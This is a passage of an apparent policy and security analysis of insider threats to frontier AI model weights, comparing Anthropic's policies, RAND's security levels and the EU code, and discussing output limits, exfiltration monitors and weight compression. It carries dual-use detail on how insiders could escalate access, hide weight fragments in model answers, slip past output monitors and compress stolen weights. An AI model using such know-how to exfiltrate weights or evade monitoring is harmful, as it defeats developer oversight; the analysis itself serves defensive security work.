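Anthropic's argument that relatively few employees could steal a model is much more convincing if the excluded group has 50 to 100 people, the lower of the two estimates, than if it has 2,000 to 3,000. Suppose, for illustration, that each person in the group has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is then between 0.5 and 1 per cent for the smaller group and between about 18 and 26 per cent for the larger one.

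Habryka's preferred fix for the policy was an explicit exception for major cloud providers. Otherwise, he suggested that Anthropic use a different word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider."

### The same line can protect or exclude

A company can apply its strictest controls to the people with the most access, or it can promise less protection against them. Both approaches need the same definition, so sorting insiders by access is weak evidence of how well a company protects itself from them.

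Excluding the upper tier is more honest than promising to stop everyone and failing, but it also lets the company weaken its promise without editing the policy. If Anthropic had let another 200 people request access to the relevant systems, its promise to stop insiders would no longer have covered those 200. Reducing access would have extended the promise to more people.

A company could avoid this by setting a maximum size for the excluded group, or by saying which weaker protection still applies to it. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for controls that would cover even the sophisticated insiders it excluded from ASL-3. It said it would remove standing high-privilege access to the weights and grant temporary access only with a justification and another employee's approval. But it described the plans as non-binding, and the footnote set no minimum standard for people with access.

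### What remains in Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it planned to do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) explained that it could meet ASL-3 alone at reasonable cost, but that the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without collective action.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It no longer divides insiders into basic and sophisticated, and the term "sophisticated insiders" appears only in the changelog entry for May 2025. During the dispute, Karnofsky had said that he would push for the next version to clarify or revise this part of the policy, and that so much specific detail was probably a mistake. The new version largely follows the latter view.

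The company still promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, but the policy no longer lists which attackers those protections should stop. Someone reading only the current text can't tell whether the company is promising protection against an engineer with access to the weights, a data-centre technician or neither.

The industry recommendations are much more demanding. They apply once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic says a developer should then make a strong argument that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" wouldn't gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on every employee and contractor, including the chief executive and the technical staff with the most access.

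This too defines insiders by access, and it covers the people whom version 2.2 excluded. It is also broader because it covers misuse of a model inside the company as well as theft. Without copying anything, an insider may be able to secretly modify a model or use internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public version.

But it is a recommendation, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it regardless of what other companies do. If Anthropic has a model above this threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though, it says it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

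Anthropic plans to monitor insiders more closely by keeping central records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. The plan doesn't sort employees into tiers, although the records would presumably be most useful for watching people whose jobs give them legitimate access.

### Other companies' frameworks

The frameworks that other leading developers published in 2025 said less about insiders than Anthropic's did.

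The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for giving people only the access they need, but didn't divide insiders into classes. In its August 2025 Risk Management Framework, xAI aimed to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing important information about its models. That could include an employee acting alone, but the framework didn't specify how much access such an employee might have.

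The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND's security levels for models with different dangerous capabilities, so it also adopted RAND's single category for insiders. The original version, from May 2024, came closer to an access tier. One of its security levels would have prevented people outside the core research group from accessing the raw model on their own, except where the business required it.

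Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would let only a core research team access a high-risk model and only a small number of experts access a critical-risk model. Meta didn't say how large either group could be or whether it included the administrators who run the underlying systems.

A developer could define the people with access broadly, as Anthropic did, and then, as Meta proposed, reduce their number as its models become more dangerous.

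### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses access to define whom a developer should vet. The code is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it meets its obligations under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

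In that chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to state which attackers their security should stop, which must include insiders. An appendix calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, permission to read or change unreleased model weights. It also calls for checks on those who have or might obtain access to the systems that manage such permissions. A developer can use other measures if they achieve the same aim.

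With the words "might reasonably obtain," the code comes close to defining insiders by reachable access. Its reference to systems that manage permissions also covers administrators who never open the weights. The table applies the code and Anthropic's 2025 footnote to the six roles described earlier.

| Role | Category in Anthropic's version 2.2 | Background check under the EU code |
|---|---|---|
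| Inference engineer | Sophisticated | Yes |
| Research scientist | Sophisticated | Probably |
| Data-centre technician | Sophisticated, if physical access counts | Probably |
| Build-system maintainer | Unclear | Probably |
| Identity administrator | Unclear | Yes |
| Recruiter | Basic | No |

A strict reading of Anthropic's footnote might make the identity administrator a basic insider, because they have no access to the systems that process the weights and don't need to request it. Anthropic would then have promised to stop the administrator but not the engineer, even though the administrator can give themselves all the access the engineer has. The company probably didn't intend this. The EU code avoids the problem by naming the systems that control access.

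The code mainly separates people who need a background check from people who don't, so it puts an engineer with standing access in the same group as a colleague who might obtain it next year. Developers also have to decide for themselves what someone might "reasonably" obtain.

### US rules

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". It must also cover catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models.

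The law therefore requires developers to consider insiders, but it doesn't define them or sort them by access. A company could comply by describing its general security programme. Anthropic says its public documents addressing such requirements include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't its only public account of these controls.

Federal standards may go further. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 under the White House accord that six companies joined in 2026. It is not yet clear whether they will distinguish between insiders by level of access. The EU code's list of people to vet would be an obvious starting point for doing so.

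### What outsiders would need to see

Greenblatt and Habryka spent much of their effort guessing at facts that Anthropic could have supplied, the most useful being the number of people in each category. A company could publish these numbers without naming anyone or describing its defences, and could give ranges if it worried that exact figures would help a spy.

A headcount is useful only if readers know whether it covers indirect access, contractors and cloud staff. Knowing how many people have standing access and how the total has changed would also help. Outsiders would learn more about insider risk from seeing the total rise from 60 to 600 in a year than from most changes to a policy's wording.

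Counts of people who can use a model should be separate from counts of people who can reach its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to one of those models, Mythos Preview, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026, so until then any count based on its own permissions would have missed these contractors.

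Anthropic already has a channel for such headcounts. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, which must describe the security measures for the models it covers. If a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must comment publicly on the report. Between them, the reviewers see every section with almost nothing removed, and they also assess whether the company was right to withhold the information. A developer that didn't want to publish its headcounts could show them to such reviewers, who could say whether the numbers support its claims.

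Anthropic has also put a number on access to sensitive information. Until July 2026, it had to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who held its regular clearance. It then changed the requirement to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the need to compartmentalise some material. This minimum is intended to make sure enough people can raise concerns. For model weights, a maximum would be the useful commitment, but the policy doesn't set one.

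## How would RAND's levels change under an access definition?

The EU code and Anthropic's 2025 footnote both sort insiders by access, but RAND's levels, which other company policies cite, still put all insiders in one category. Basing those levels on access would mean splitting RAND's ranking of attackers in two and deciding again what each level should stop. RAND has not proposed the revision below, but it did invite readers to adapt its categories where their own threats differ.

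### Two scales instead of one

Removing insiders from OC3 takes little more than deleting one sentence. The category then covers only outside groups, and the ranking of outside attackers stays the same.

Prior access also appears in OC5, whose attackers have state infrastructure and "access developed over decades". Some of that may be access to things the developer doesn't own, such as telephone networks, and it belongs with the attacker's other resources. But an employee who has secretly worked for an intelligence agency since before joining the company gives the agency access to the developer itself, and that kind of access moves to a second scale.

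The second scale measures starting access, meaning what the people behind an operation can reach at the developer before the attack begins. The five illustrative tiers described earlier can make up most of this scale, from staff with no known path to the weights (tier 1) to people who control everyone else's access (tier 5). It also needs a step below tier 1 for outsiders, because even a tier 1 employee such as a recruiter has a badge, a laptop and a company account.

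An access definition would describe each operation by its operational capacity and its starting access. Operational capacity depends on the skill, people, time, money and infrastructure behind the operation. Starting access is the highest tier that its participants hold, alone or together.

Help from AI counts towards capacity. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) similarly describes the means of insiders who misuse a developer's own models as their skills and resources combined with the extra capability the models give them. RAND's definitions allow this because they compare whole operations rather than people's qualifications. If a recruiter's AI agent can do what a competent hacker could do in several weeks, the recruiter's operation counts as OC2.

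### The grid

The two scales form a grid of 30 cells. The placements below assume that the researcher, the recruiter and the identity administrator each act alone, and that the researcher is reasonably good at computer security.

| Starting access | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | Crime group | | |
| Tier 1: no known path to the weights | Recruiter | Recruiter with a capable AI agent | | | |
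| Tier 2: use through a restricted interface | | | | | |
| Tier 3: running code against the weights | | Disgruntled researcher | | | |
| Tier 4: reading or copying the weights | | | | Engineer recruited by a state | |
| Tier 5: controlling others' access | Identity administrator | | | | |

On RAND's current scale, the crime group, the researcher, the administrator and the recruiter are in OC3, and the engineer is in OC4 because of the sponsor.

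The recruiter appears twice because an AI agent moves the operation one column to the right without changing its starting access. A new permission would move the operation down instead. Bribery can combine two positions, so if the crime group recruits the identity administrator, the operation has both OC3 capacity and tier 5 access, which is much more dangerous than either alone.

### What happens to the cumulative rule

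RAND's cumulative rule still holds along any row, because a state agency with no access can do whatever a crime group with no access can. It also holds reasonably well down any column.

RAND's rule that each level includes the abilities of the levels below it fails when one operation has more capacity and another has more access. An identity administrator can add an account to the group that reads the weights, whereas a crime group would have to break in first. But the crime group can find an unknown software flaw and write an exploit for it, which the administrator probably can't do. Neither has all of the other's abilities, so ranking both on a single scale under RAND's rule would misdescribe one of them.

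About a third of the grid's 435 possible pairs are of this kind. Any two columns and any two rows contain exactly one such pair, so there are 10 × 15 = 150 of them.

RAND's order is useful in practice because protection against a higher category should also work against the lower ones. That wouldn't hold if a developer made a single order by adding up points for capacity and access. Better defences against software flaws could stop the crime group and do nothing about the administrator. If every new permission needed a second person's approval, that could stop the administrator, but the crime group could still get in through a flawed server.

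If AI agents made skill irrelevant by giving every employee OC2 capacity, all insiders acting alone would be in the same column of the grid, and access alone would determine their rank. Insiders with outside backing would still be further to the right, because an AI agent can supply expertise but not a state's money or legal protection.

### SL2 and the employee with expert help

RAND left insiders out of SL2, the level that should stop one competent hacker working for several weeks. Leaving them out was easier to justify when an employee such as a recruiter would have needed years of training to gain that hacker's skills. In the experiments described earlier, AI agents completed practice attacks with little or no security knowledge from the user, although mostly on networks that nobody was defending.

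RAND's own scores add to the doubt. Social engineering scores 4 for OC2, which means a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success. A developer that wants to stop most OC2 attackers should therefore expect some of them to obtain an employee's account. Defences that can stop a hacker using a recruiter's account should also have a good chance of stopping a recruiter with an AI agent as capable as the hacker, although the recruiter has some extra advantages, such as being able to enter the building and knowing whom to ask.

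But SL2 also requires physical security keys, which make accounts much harder to steal. A developer might meet SL2 mainly by keeping hackers out of employees' accounts, with only weak barriers for anyone already logged in. The recruiter would then get past the developer's best defence by logging in as usual. Outsiders could not tell which kind of SL2 system a developer had.

The gap affects models that developers consider dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which recommends protection roughly equivalent to SL2 for models that give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy states that a leak of such a model "could be highly damaging", but SL2, as RAND defines it, offers no assurance that an employee couldn't leak one.

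Many developers may have been near this level recently. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the group that later drafted the SL5 standard, said that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She called this her own estimate, since no company publishes its level.

A realistic change would be to extend SL2 to cover tier 1 employees who act alone with the best AI agent they can get. Covering every insider would go too far, because RAND lets everyone on the relevant development team have access at that level. A developer could test the extended protection by giving testers a recruiter's laptop and account and seeing whether they can reach the weights. RAND first asks for tests of insider threats at SL3, but this one should be cheap enough for SL2.

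One drawback of adding insiders to SL2 is that it would reopen debate about the level's measures. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about the measures for SL1 and SL2 than about those for higher levels.

### Which insiders SL3 would stop

Some SL3 measures would be useful at SL2. RAND introduces continuous human monitoring and automatic detection of unusual behaviour only at SL3, but automatic alerts should work especially well against tier 1 employees, who have no ordinary reason to open the systems that hold the weights. A programme for reporting security concerns would also cost little, as would requiring a second person to approve changes to the list of people who can reach the weights, because that would affect only a few administrators.

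The more disruptive measures, including regular rescreening and permitted interfaces, could stay at SL3. Moving a few others to a lower level would fit RAND's advice. RAND generally recommends finishing one level before starting the next, but says a developer in a hurry may need to start early on higher-level measures that take a long time to implement.

RAND's SL3 measures should stop most people in tiers 1 and 2. They should also stop a tier 3 researcher, provided the permitted interface works and the researcher can't run arbitrary code and send out unlimited results.

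Tiers 4 and 5 are harder. SL3 mainly reduces the number of people in them, since authorised users are supposed to reach the weights only through a permitted interface. An engineer who can still copy the weights in an emergency has already passed the barriers that stop everyone else. The identity administrator stays in tier 5 unless someone else must approve changes to permissions, including changes to the approval system itself.

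Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 suggests this limit is real. As *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes, the company's February 2026 risk report still kept sophisticated insiders out of scope because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Other developers may do better, but Anthropic's admission is reason to doubt any SL3 claim that covers all insiders without qualification.

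RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. An engineer whose job takes them through some of those layers has fewer left to get through than an outsider does.

| Level | Outsider | Engineer whose job gets them past half the layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 0.3² = 9% | 0.3 = 30% |
| SL4 | 0.3⁴ = 0.8% | 0.3² = 9% |
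| SL5 | 0.3⁸ = 0.007% | 0.3⁴ = 0.8% |

With these numbers, the engineer always has a one-level advantage over an outsider of equal ability, so a developer would need SL4 to be as safe from the engineer as SL3 makes it from the outsider.

### State-backed insiders at SL4 and SL5

RAND classifies a state-backed insider by the sponsor's capacity. This is reasonable because an intelligence agency can provide training, equipment and somewhere to send the files, but it doesn't account for the access the insider already has. A company recruiter working for the agency would still have to get access to the weights, whereas an identity administrator might only need to be told which account to add. Both are OC4 operations on the present scale if a typical state operation is behind them, but on the grid the recruiter has tier 1 access and the administrator has tier 5.

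A capable state probably won't stay in the top row for long. RAND's scores for bribery and planted candidates, given earlier, are much higher for states than for lone hackers, and extortion scores the same as bribery. The scores would be lower against a developer with SL4 protection, but anyone planning for these attackers should assume they will get help from an insider.

Which tier an agency's recruit comes from depends partly on how many people are available in each tier. Suppose an agency has an independent 2 per cent chance of recruiting each employee it approaches. If 30 people are in tiers 4 and 5, approaching all of them gives it about a 45 per cent chance of recruiting at least one. With 85 people, the chance is about 82 per cent. A real agency would approach far fewer, because any of them might report the approach, so these figures are better for comparing the two group sizes than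 for predicting success.

The same reasoning applies to gaps in a developer's promises. If the developer covers state-backed insiders only up to tier 3, a state that knows this has good reason to look for someone in tier 4.

The table shows one possible revision. "Up to OC2" means that the insider, with any help from AI or other people, has no more than OC2 capacity.

| Level | Insiders covered now | Insiders covered after the revision |
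|---|---|---|
| SL2 | None | Tier 1, up to OC2 |
| SL3 | All, unless a state backs them | Tiers 1 to 3, up to OC3 |
| SL4 | All, including those in most standard state operations | Tiers 1 to 3, up to OC4, and tiers 4 and 5, up to OC3 |
| SL5 | All, including those in most top-priority state operations | All tiers, up to OC5 |

The revised SL3 and SL4 guarantee less than RAND's versions. RAND's SL3 measures probably can't stop everyone in tiers 4 and 5, so the narrower guarantee is closer to what a developer could deliver. SL5 stays as broad as before because it is meant to stop states that would look for any gap.

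### Why insiders need their own scores

Some of RAND's OC3 scores hide the difference between crime groups and insiders, and are also hard to reconcile with OC3 including insiders at all. Direct physical access to sensitive systems gets a 3, or a 40 to 60 per cent chance. A data-centre technician has that access every working day, so a score based on the most capable member of OC3 should arguably be a 5. The experts may have been thinking of outsiders or a less privileged insider when they scored this method.

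Other methods don't apply to some insiders. An identity administrator doesn't need to escalate privileges, so a low score for that method would wrongly suggest that they are less dangerous. An insider column needs a "not needed" entry as well as scores from 1 to 5.

Under RAND's rules, a score combines the chance that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that they are willing to go ahead despite the risk. Two rows can show how this would work for insiders. The numbers below are assumptions, not measurements:

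- The target has roughly SL1 protection, as in RAND's table.
- The chance that a usable weakness exists is 0.9 for privilege escalation and 0.5 for extra, less secure copies of the weights.
- The insider has already decided to steal the weights and has a 0.8 chance of going ahead once they find a way.
- Each cell gives the insider's chance of exploiting the weakness if it exists, followed by the overall chance of success and the resulting score.

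| Attack method | Recruiter alone | Recruiter with AI agent | Researcher alone | Researcher with AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | 0.1: 7%, score 1 | 0.6: 43%, score 3 | 0.5: 36%, score 2 | 0.8: 58%, score 3 |
| Extra copies of the weights | 0.1: 4%, score 1 | 0.4: 16%, score 1 | 0.9: 36%, score 2 | 0.95: 38%, score 2 |

For example, the recruiter with an AI agent has a 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43 chance of escalating their privileges.

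In the first row, AI removes the difference in score between the recruiter and the researcher. In the second, the difference remains because the researcher may remember where a team left an old copy and already have permission to open it. An AI agent can search only what the recruiter's account can access, unless it first gains more access.

Under RAND's starting rule, a security level needs measures against any attack that scores above 1. The recruiter's score rises from 1 to 3, so if SL2 covered tier 1 employees, it would need to include protection against privilege escalation by ordinary staff.

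The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The recruiter's score exceeds 1 if the AI agent can exploit an existing weakness more than about 28 per cent of the time, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests, described earlier, found higher success rates on both simulated company networks. A real company would have people monitoring its network, which could bring the success rate below 28 per cent, so developers would need to test this on their own networks.

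Separate columns would take a lot of work. RAND's table has 190 scores, from 38 methods and five categories of attacker. Adding a column for each of the five tiers would double that, and most of RAND's experts commented on only a minority of the original methods. RAND could reduce the work by scoring tiers 1, 3 and 5 first, then scoring tiers 2 and 4 only where the experts disagreed about which neighbouring tier's score to use.

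### Other proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several groups have tried to extend RAND's framework or replace parts of it, but none of the proposals below would take insiders out of OC3.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes closest to a two-scale approach. It has five access-based levels for staff, using a single column of the grid and sorting staff by row.

The developer would review each position's level every year and whenever someone's duties or access changed significantly. Everyone would complete a detailed background form modelled on the one the US government uses for clearances. People in the top two levels would also have interviews, and investigators would speak to their references. From the third level up, people would have to report foreign contacts. From the fourth they would also give notice of travel, and at the fifth they would face restrictions after leaving the company.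 The time between screenings would differ much less between levels, from 18 months at the lowest to 13 at the highest.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a determined state, and list this as an open question. They would therefore require two people to authorise critical operations on the weights, at least one of them from the highest level. Their draft doesn't cover how SL2 or SL3 should treat insiders, so it doesn't help developers who are aiming for those levels rather than SL5.

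Other proposals mainly set targets on the existing scale. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme in which personnel security is one of five areas of work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that a company should give stronger protection to models it uses only internally if they pose more risk than its best public model, and that this protection should stop at least OC4 attackers. Under RAND's cumulative rule, that minimum includes all the insiders in OC3. On the grid, the company would also have to say whether the minimum covers an identity administrator or only people with less access.

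Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who added the separate levels for know-how, said that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on know-how. RAND has therefore already accepted that one number can't describe all of a developer's security. Participants in the same study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five categories of attacker, including OC1. That finding concerned know-how, which can leak in a conversation, so it doesn't transfer directly to weights, but it fits poorly with the idea that insiders matter only from OC3 upward.

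Two research papers move further from a single ranking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes instead of one overall level. The paper covers models whose weights the developer plans to publish, so keeping insiders away from the weights matters much less.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) defines attackers entirely by their position. One can influence the supply chain, another can send requests to the model from outside, and the third is an insider with authorised access to data. The method uses the documented controls to determine whether each attack is feasible, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Two auditors with the same documents should reach the same answer, which is a clear advantage over expert scores. But the method has only one kind of insider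 and doesn't separate a lone hacker from an intelligence agency, so it would be little help in choosing between SL3 and SL5.

### The case for keeping one scale

A single scale is easy to use. Nevo and colleagues wrote that many general security frameworks had moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation define its own requirements. They chose fixed levels because organisations that set their own requirements can differ widely on what counts as secure, which is a problem when a failure could harm the public. A grid of 30 cells would bring back some of that freedom, so a company could promise only what it already does. Gekker and colleagues also included harmonised terminology in their agenda for AI security.

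Company policies also refer to the current levels. The policy reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* aligns the developer with the "security goals and principles" of RAND's framework, not its lists of measures. If RAND changed which insiders SL3 should stop, that company's commitments could change in meaning without the company editing them. Some would become weaker under the revision above. RAND could limit the confusion by dating each version of its levels, so that a promise to meet the 2024 version kept its meaning.

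Supporters of the present scale can also point out that SL3 already includes guidance to assume unexpected access, as well as measures against insiders. A developer that follows the whole list of measures will be reasonably well protected from most of its staff, however RAND classifies them. This is the best argument for leaving the scale alone, but it applies only to developers that adopt the measures. A company that adopts only the goals commits to stopping "insider threats" and has to decide for itself which insiders that means.

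Finally, RAND could update its estimates to account for better AI without changing the categories. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) did something similar for cyberattacks in general. It kept RAND's operational capacities (OCs) and estimated the number of attacks (attackers multiplied by attempts per attacker) with and without AI in different scenarios. The largest increases were in phishing by OC1 attackers and data breaches by OC2 attackers.

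That approach works well for outsiders, but it can't fix the OC3 scores for insiders. If AI increased the number of employees able to attempt privilege escalation from 50 to 500, and each made twice as many attempts, the total number of attempts would rise twentyfold. RAND's OC3 score for privilege escalation would stay at 5, because 5 is the maximum and the score describes a single operation.

A smaller change would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. RAND could keep the five levels and their names, and ask any developer that claims SL3 or higher to state the highest insider tier it covers and how many people are above that tier. A developer might claim SL3 for insiders up to tier 3, with 12 people above it. The claim would still be short enough for a company policy, and a regulator could ask what protects the weights from those 12 people.

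## How far can access to model weights be cut?

A developer that promises protection against insiders up to tier 3 has to decide how few people it can leave above that tier. In its detailed measures for SL3, RAND suggested letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights behind an output limit, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Nobody would have persistent access, and no outside service would have any access.

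These caps are already access tiers, because the more power a level of access gives over the weights, the fewer people are allowed to have it. But RAND uses the caps only in its controls and does not distinguish between insiders in its threat categories.

The ban on persistent access could be strict or loose, depending on how often people must renew their permissions. A permission that lasts three months differs little from standing access. If each of the 20 people who can make copies held that permission for only two hours a month, then for roughly 95 per cent of the month nobody could copy the weights without making a new request.

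### Three ways to work with the weights

RAND described three kinds of permitted interface, the restricted ways of working with the weights that SL3 requires.

**Reviewed functions.** The security team approves a short list of functions that it considers hard to misuse. The simplest takes in text and returns the model's answer. RAND proposed two more for researchers who want to fine-tune a model, meaning train it further after its main training. One runs inputs through the model and returns the results from its final layer. The other takes a signal showing how those results should change and passes it back through the model. With these two functions, a researcher can train the model towards a new goal without seeing its weights.

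Limiting staff to a set of reviewed functions suits planned work, such as testing a model or training it on new examples. It rules out much open-ended research. For example, a researcher studying what a group of numbers in the middle of the model does would need a function that nobody has written yet. Reviewers also have to consider what a program could obtain by calling a function millions of times, since even a function that returns a single weight would return them all if called enough times.

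**Any code, with an output limit.** Researchers upload any code and data to a secure server, which limits how fast it sends back results. They can debug the model, study its internal workings and try experiments that no reviewer expected, as long as the results are small, such as a chart or a table. They can't move gigabytes of intermediate results to another machine for analysis, and they might use up their output allowance by accident.

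On an **isolated network**, engineers can use any code and see unlimited output, but the computers have no outside connections and no storage device may enter or leave the room. This arrangement is the most flexible for research, but it is expensive and hard to extend to many people. Its security also depends on how little a person can carry out in their memory or on paper. RAND warned that it may become harder to make sure nobody is carrying a digital device.

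Many existing tools, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internal workings, need full access to the weights, so they don't work with any of these interfaces. To reach SL3, a developer therefore has to rebuild the tools its researchers use every day, as well as remove people from the access list.

Some copying of the weights has to continue, for instance when the company opens a new data centre. RAND proposes that several people approve each case, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and that the number of copies be fixed in advance.

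### How much an output limit can hold back

For researchers running their own code, RAND suggested keeping total output each year below about 1 per cent of the size of the weights. Its example was a server that releases 400 KB an hour. That adds up to 3.5 GB a year, so copying out a 1 TB model would take about 285 years.

RAND also suggested limiting each approved researcher to 1 GB of output a month and fixing the number of accounts, for example at 50. One researcher would need 83 years to move 1 TB at that rate, but 50 researchers, or one attacker controlling 50 accounts, could do it in 20 months.

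A thief may need much less data than the full file contains. Many models still work fairly well when each weight is stored less precisely, and some consist of separate components, a few of which might be dangerous on their own. RAND therefore advised developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. The last column of the table is based on that assumption.

| Output limit | Output in a year | Time to move 1 TB | Time to move 100 GB |
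|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour in total | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| 1 per cent of a 1 TB model a year in total | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| One account with 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 83 years | 8 years |
| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

These examples can't all apply to the same server. At 400 KB an hour, the server releases about 290 MB a month, which is less than a third of one researcher's quota. The 50 quotas together allow 60 times as much as the 1 per cent ceiling. To stay under that ceiling, the 50 researchers could average no more than about 17 MB a month each.

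Individual quotas and a total ceiling are separate controls. A quota limits what one person can take, or what a thief can take with that person's credentials, but not the total taken by a group acting together or by an administrator who can create more accounts. A total ceiling works however many accounts are involved, but on its own it would let one person use up everyone's allowance. The ceiling also has to cover all copies of the weights combined. If ten servers each hold a copy and each may release 1 per cent a year, together they may release 10 per cent a year.

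RAND justified a low limit, 400 KB an hour, partly by saying that a researcher can't read more than about 100 bits per second. But that limit is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, per second, so RAND may have confused bits with bytes. 100 bits per second is still a reasonable estimate of reading speed. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in roughly 200 bits of plain text per second, and compression would shrink that. The limit therefore leaves room for several people to read results at once, but much less room for AI agents, which read far faster. An agent that analyses large results would have to run inside the secure environment.

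The SL3 limit covers only this one interface. At SL4, RAND would limit all data leaving the protected area to perhaps 5 per cent of the size of the weights a year. Hardware such as low-capacity cables would enforce the limit, so that someone who took over the software couldn't raise it. At SL5, up to 50 GB a month could leave an isolated network. For a 1 TB model that is 60 per cent a year, far above the SL4 limit, but transfers would be rare and several people would have to review and approve each one.

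### The public service has to send something out

A developer can limit researchers to a few megabytes a month, but it can't limit the total sent to customers that tightly. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much data an AI service sends out by assuming that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 KB. With 100 million users, that comes to 3 TB a day, not much less than the 3.6 TB size of the model it considers. A yearly limit of 5 per cent of the model's size would allow its servers to send out about 0.5 GB a day, roughly one six-thousandth of that traffic.

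Pictures, speech and video make the problem worse. Under the same assumptions, a user who also receives half an hour of video gets more than 1 GB a day, which exceeds the monthly quota in RAND's example for a trusted researcher. Brown and colleagues suggested keeping the servers that hold the language model physically separate from those that send finished media to users, so that the servers with the weights would need to release only text.

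Another approach is to check the answers sent to customers. An inference engineer or a build-system maintainer might control a server that produces these answers, and could try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking ones. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) had a trusted second server check whether the model would have produced each answer. Some hidden data could still get through, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different machines, so a small mismatch isn't proof of tampering.

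On a model with 30 billion weights, their method reduced the share of output that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent. They estimate that leaking a 1 TB model through a busy service would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. A very fast leak is over before anyone can act, but one that lasts for weeks gives security staff time to find it. If a leak takes years, the model may no longer be worth much by the time it is complete.

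Slow leaks are harder to spot because each answer contains little evidence. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a monitor that adds up weak signs across many answers. On all four models they tried, it caught a less well-informed attacker every time, typically within 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. It failed to catch some better-informed attackers within 250 answers. Those leaks would be slow enough to delay the theft of a whole model, but not of a small secret. Output checks can therefore limit leaks of this kind but not prevent them all, and they help against an insider only if that person doesn't also control the server that runs them.

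### Making the answers smaller

A developer can also set a tighter limit if its customers' answers take up less space. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) pointed out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they got in. They had a model rewrite its answers more concisely and then compressed them, which reduced the text to about 3 per cent of its original size. For the service with 100 million users, that would turn 3 TB a day into 90 GB, which is still about 180 times what the 5 per cent limit would allow.

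The same team also tried a much more extreme method, in which a weaker model outside the secure area writes the answer and the stronger model inside only answers ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only ten bits therefore leave the secure area. On tests in mathematics, science and coding, the weaker model then solved between 7 and 72 per cent of the problems that it had missed but the stronger model could solve.

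Those results probably overstate how useful the method would be. The stronger model answered the questions with access to the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in real use. The weaker model also did nearly as well or better on most of the tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from the weaker model checking its own work. For now, customers would lose most of what they pay the stronger model for under a limit this tight.

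Rinberg and colleagues proposed stricter limits for more capable models. They acknowledged that varying the limits this way might add nothing if every model above a certain size were extremely dangerous.

### Weights can shrink too

Thieves can also use compression. A company that compresses a model for its own use needs the smaller version to run quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues found that this allows much greater compression. They shrank one small model 16-fold, and after repair it scored 54.9 per cent on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original.

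The evidence for larger models is weaker. When the team shrank a model several times larger to about a tenth of its size, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, although they gave it far less repair training. They suggested that large models could be compressed 100-fold or more, but didn't fully test how well the compressed models would work.

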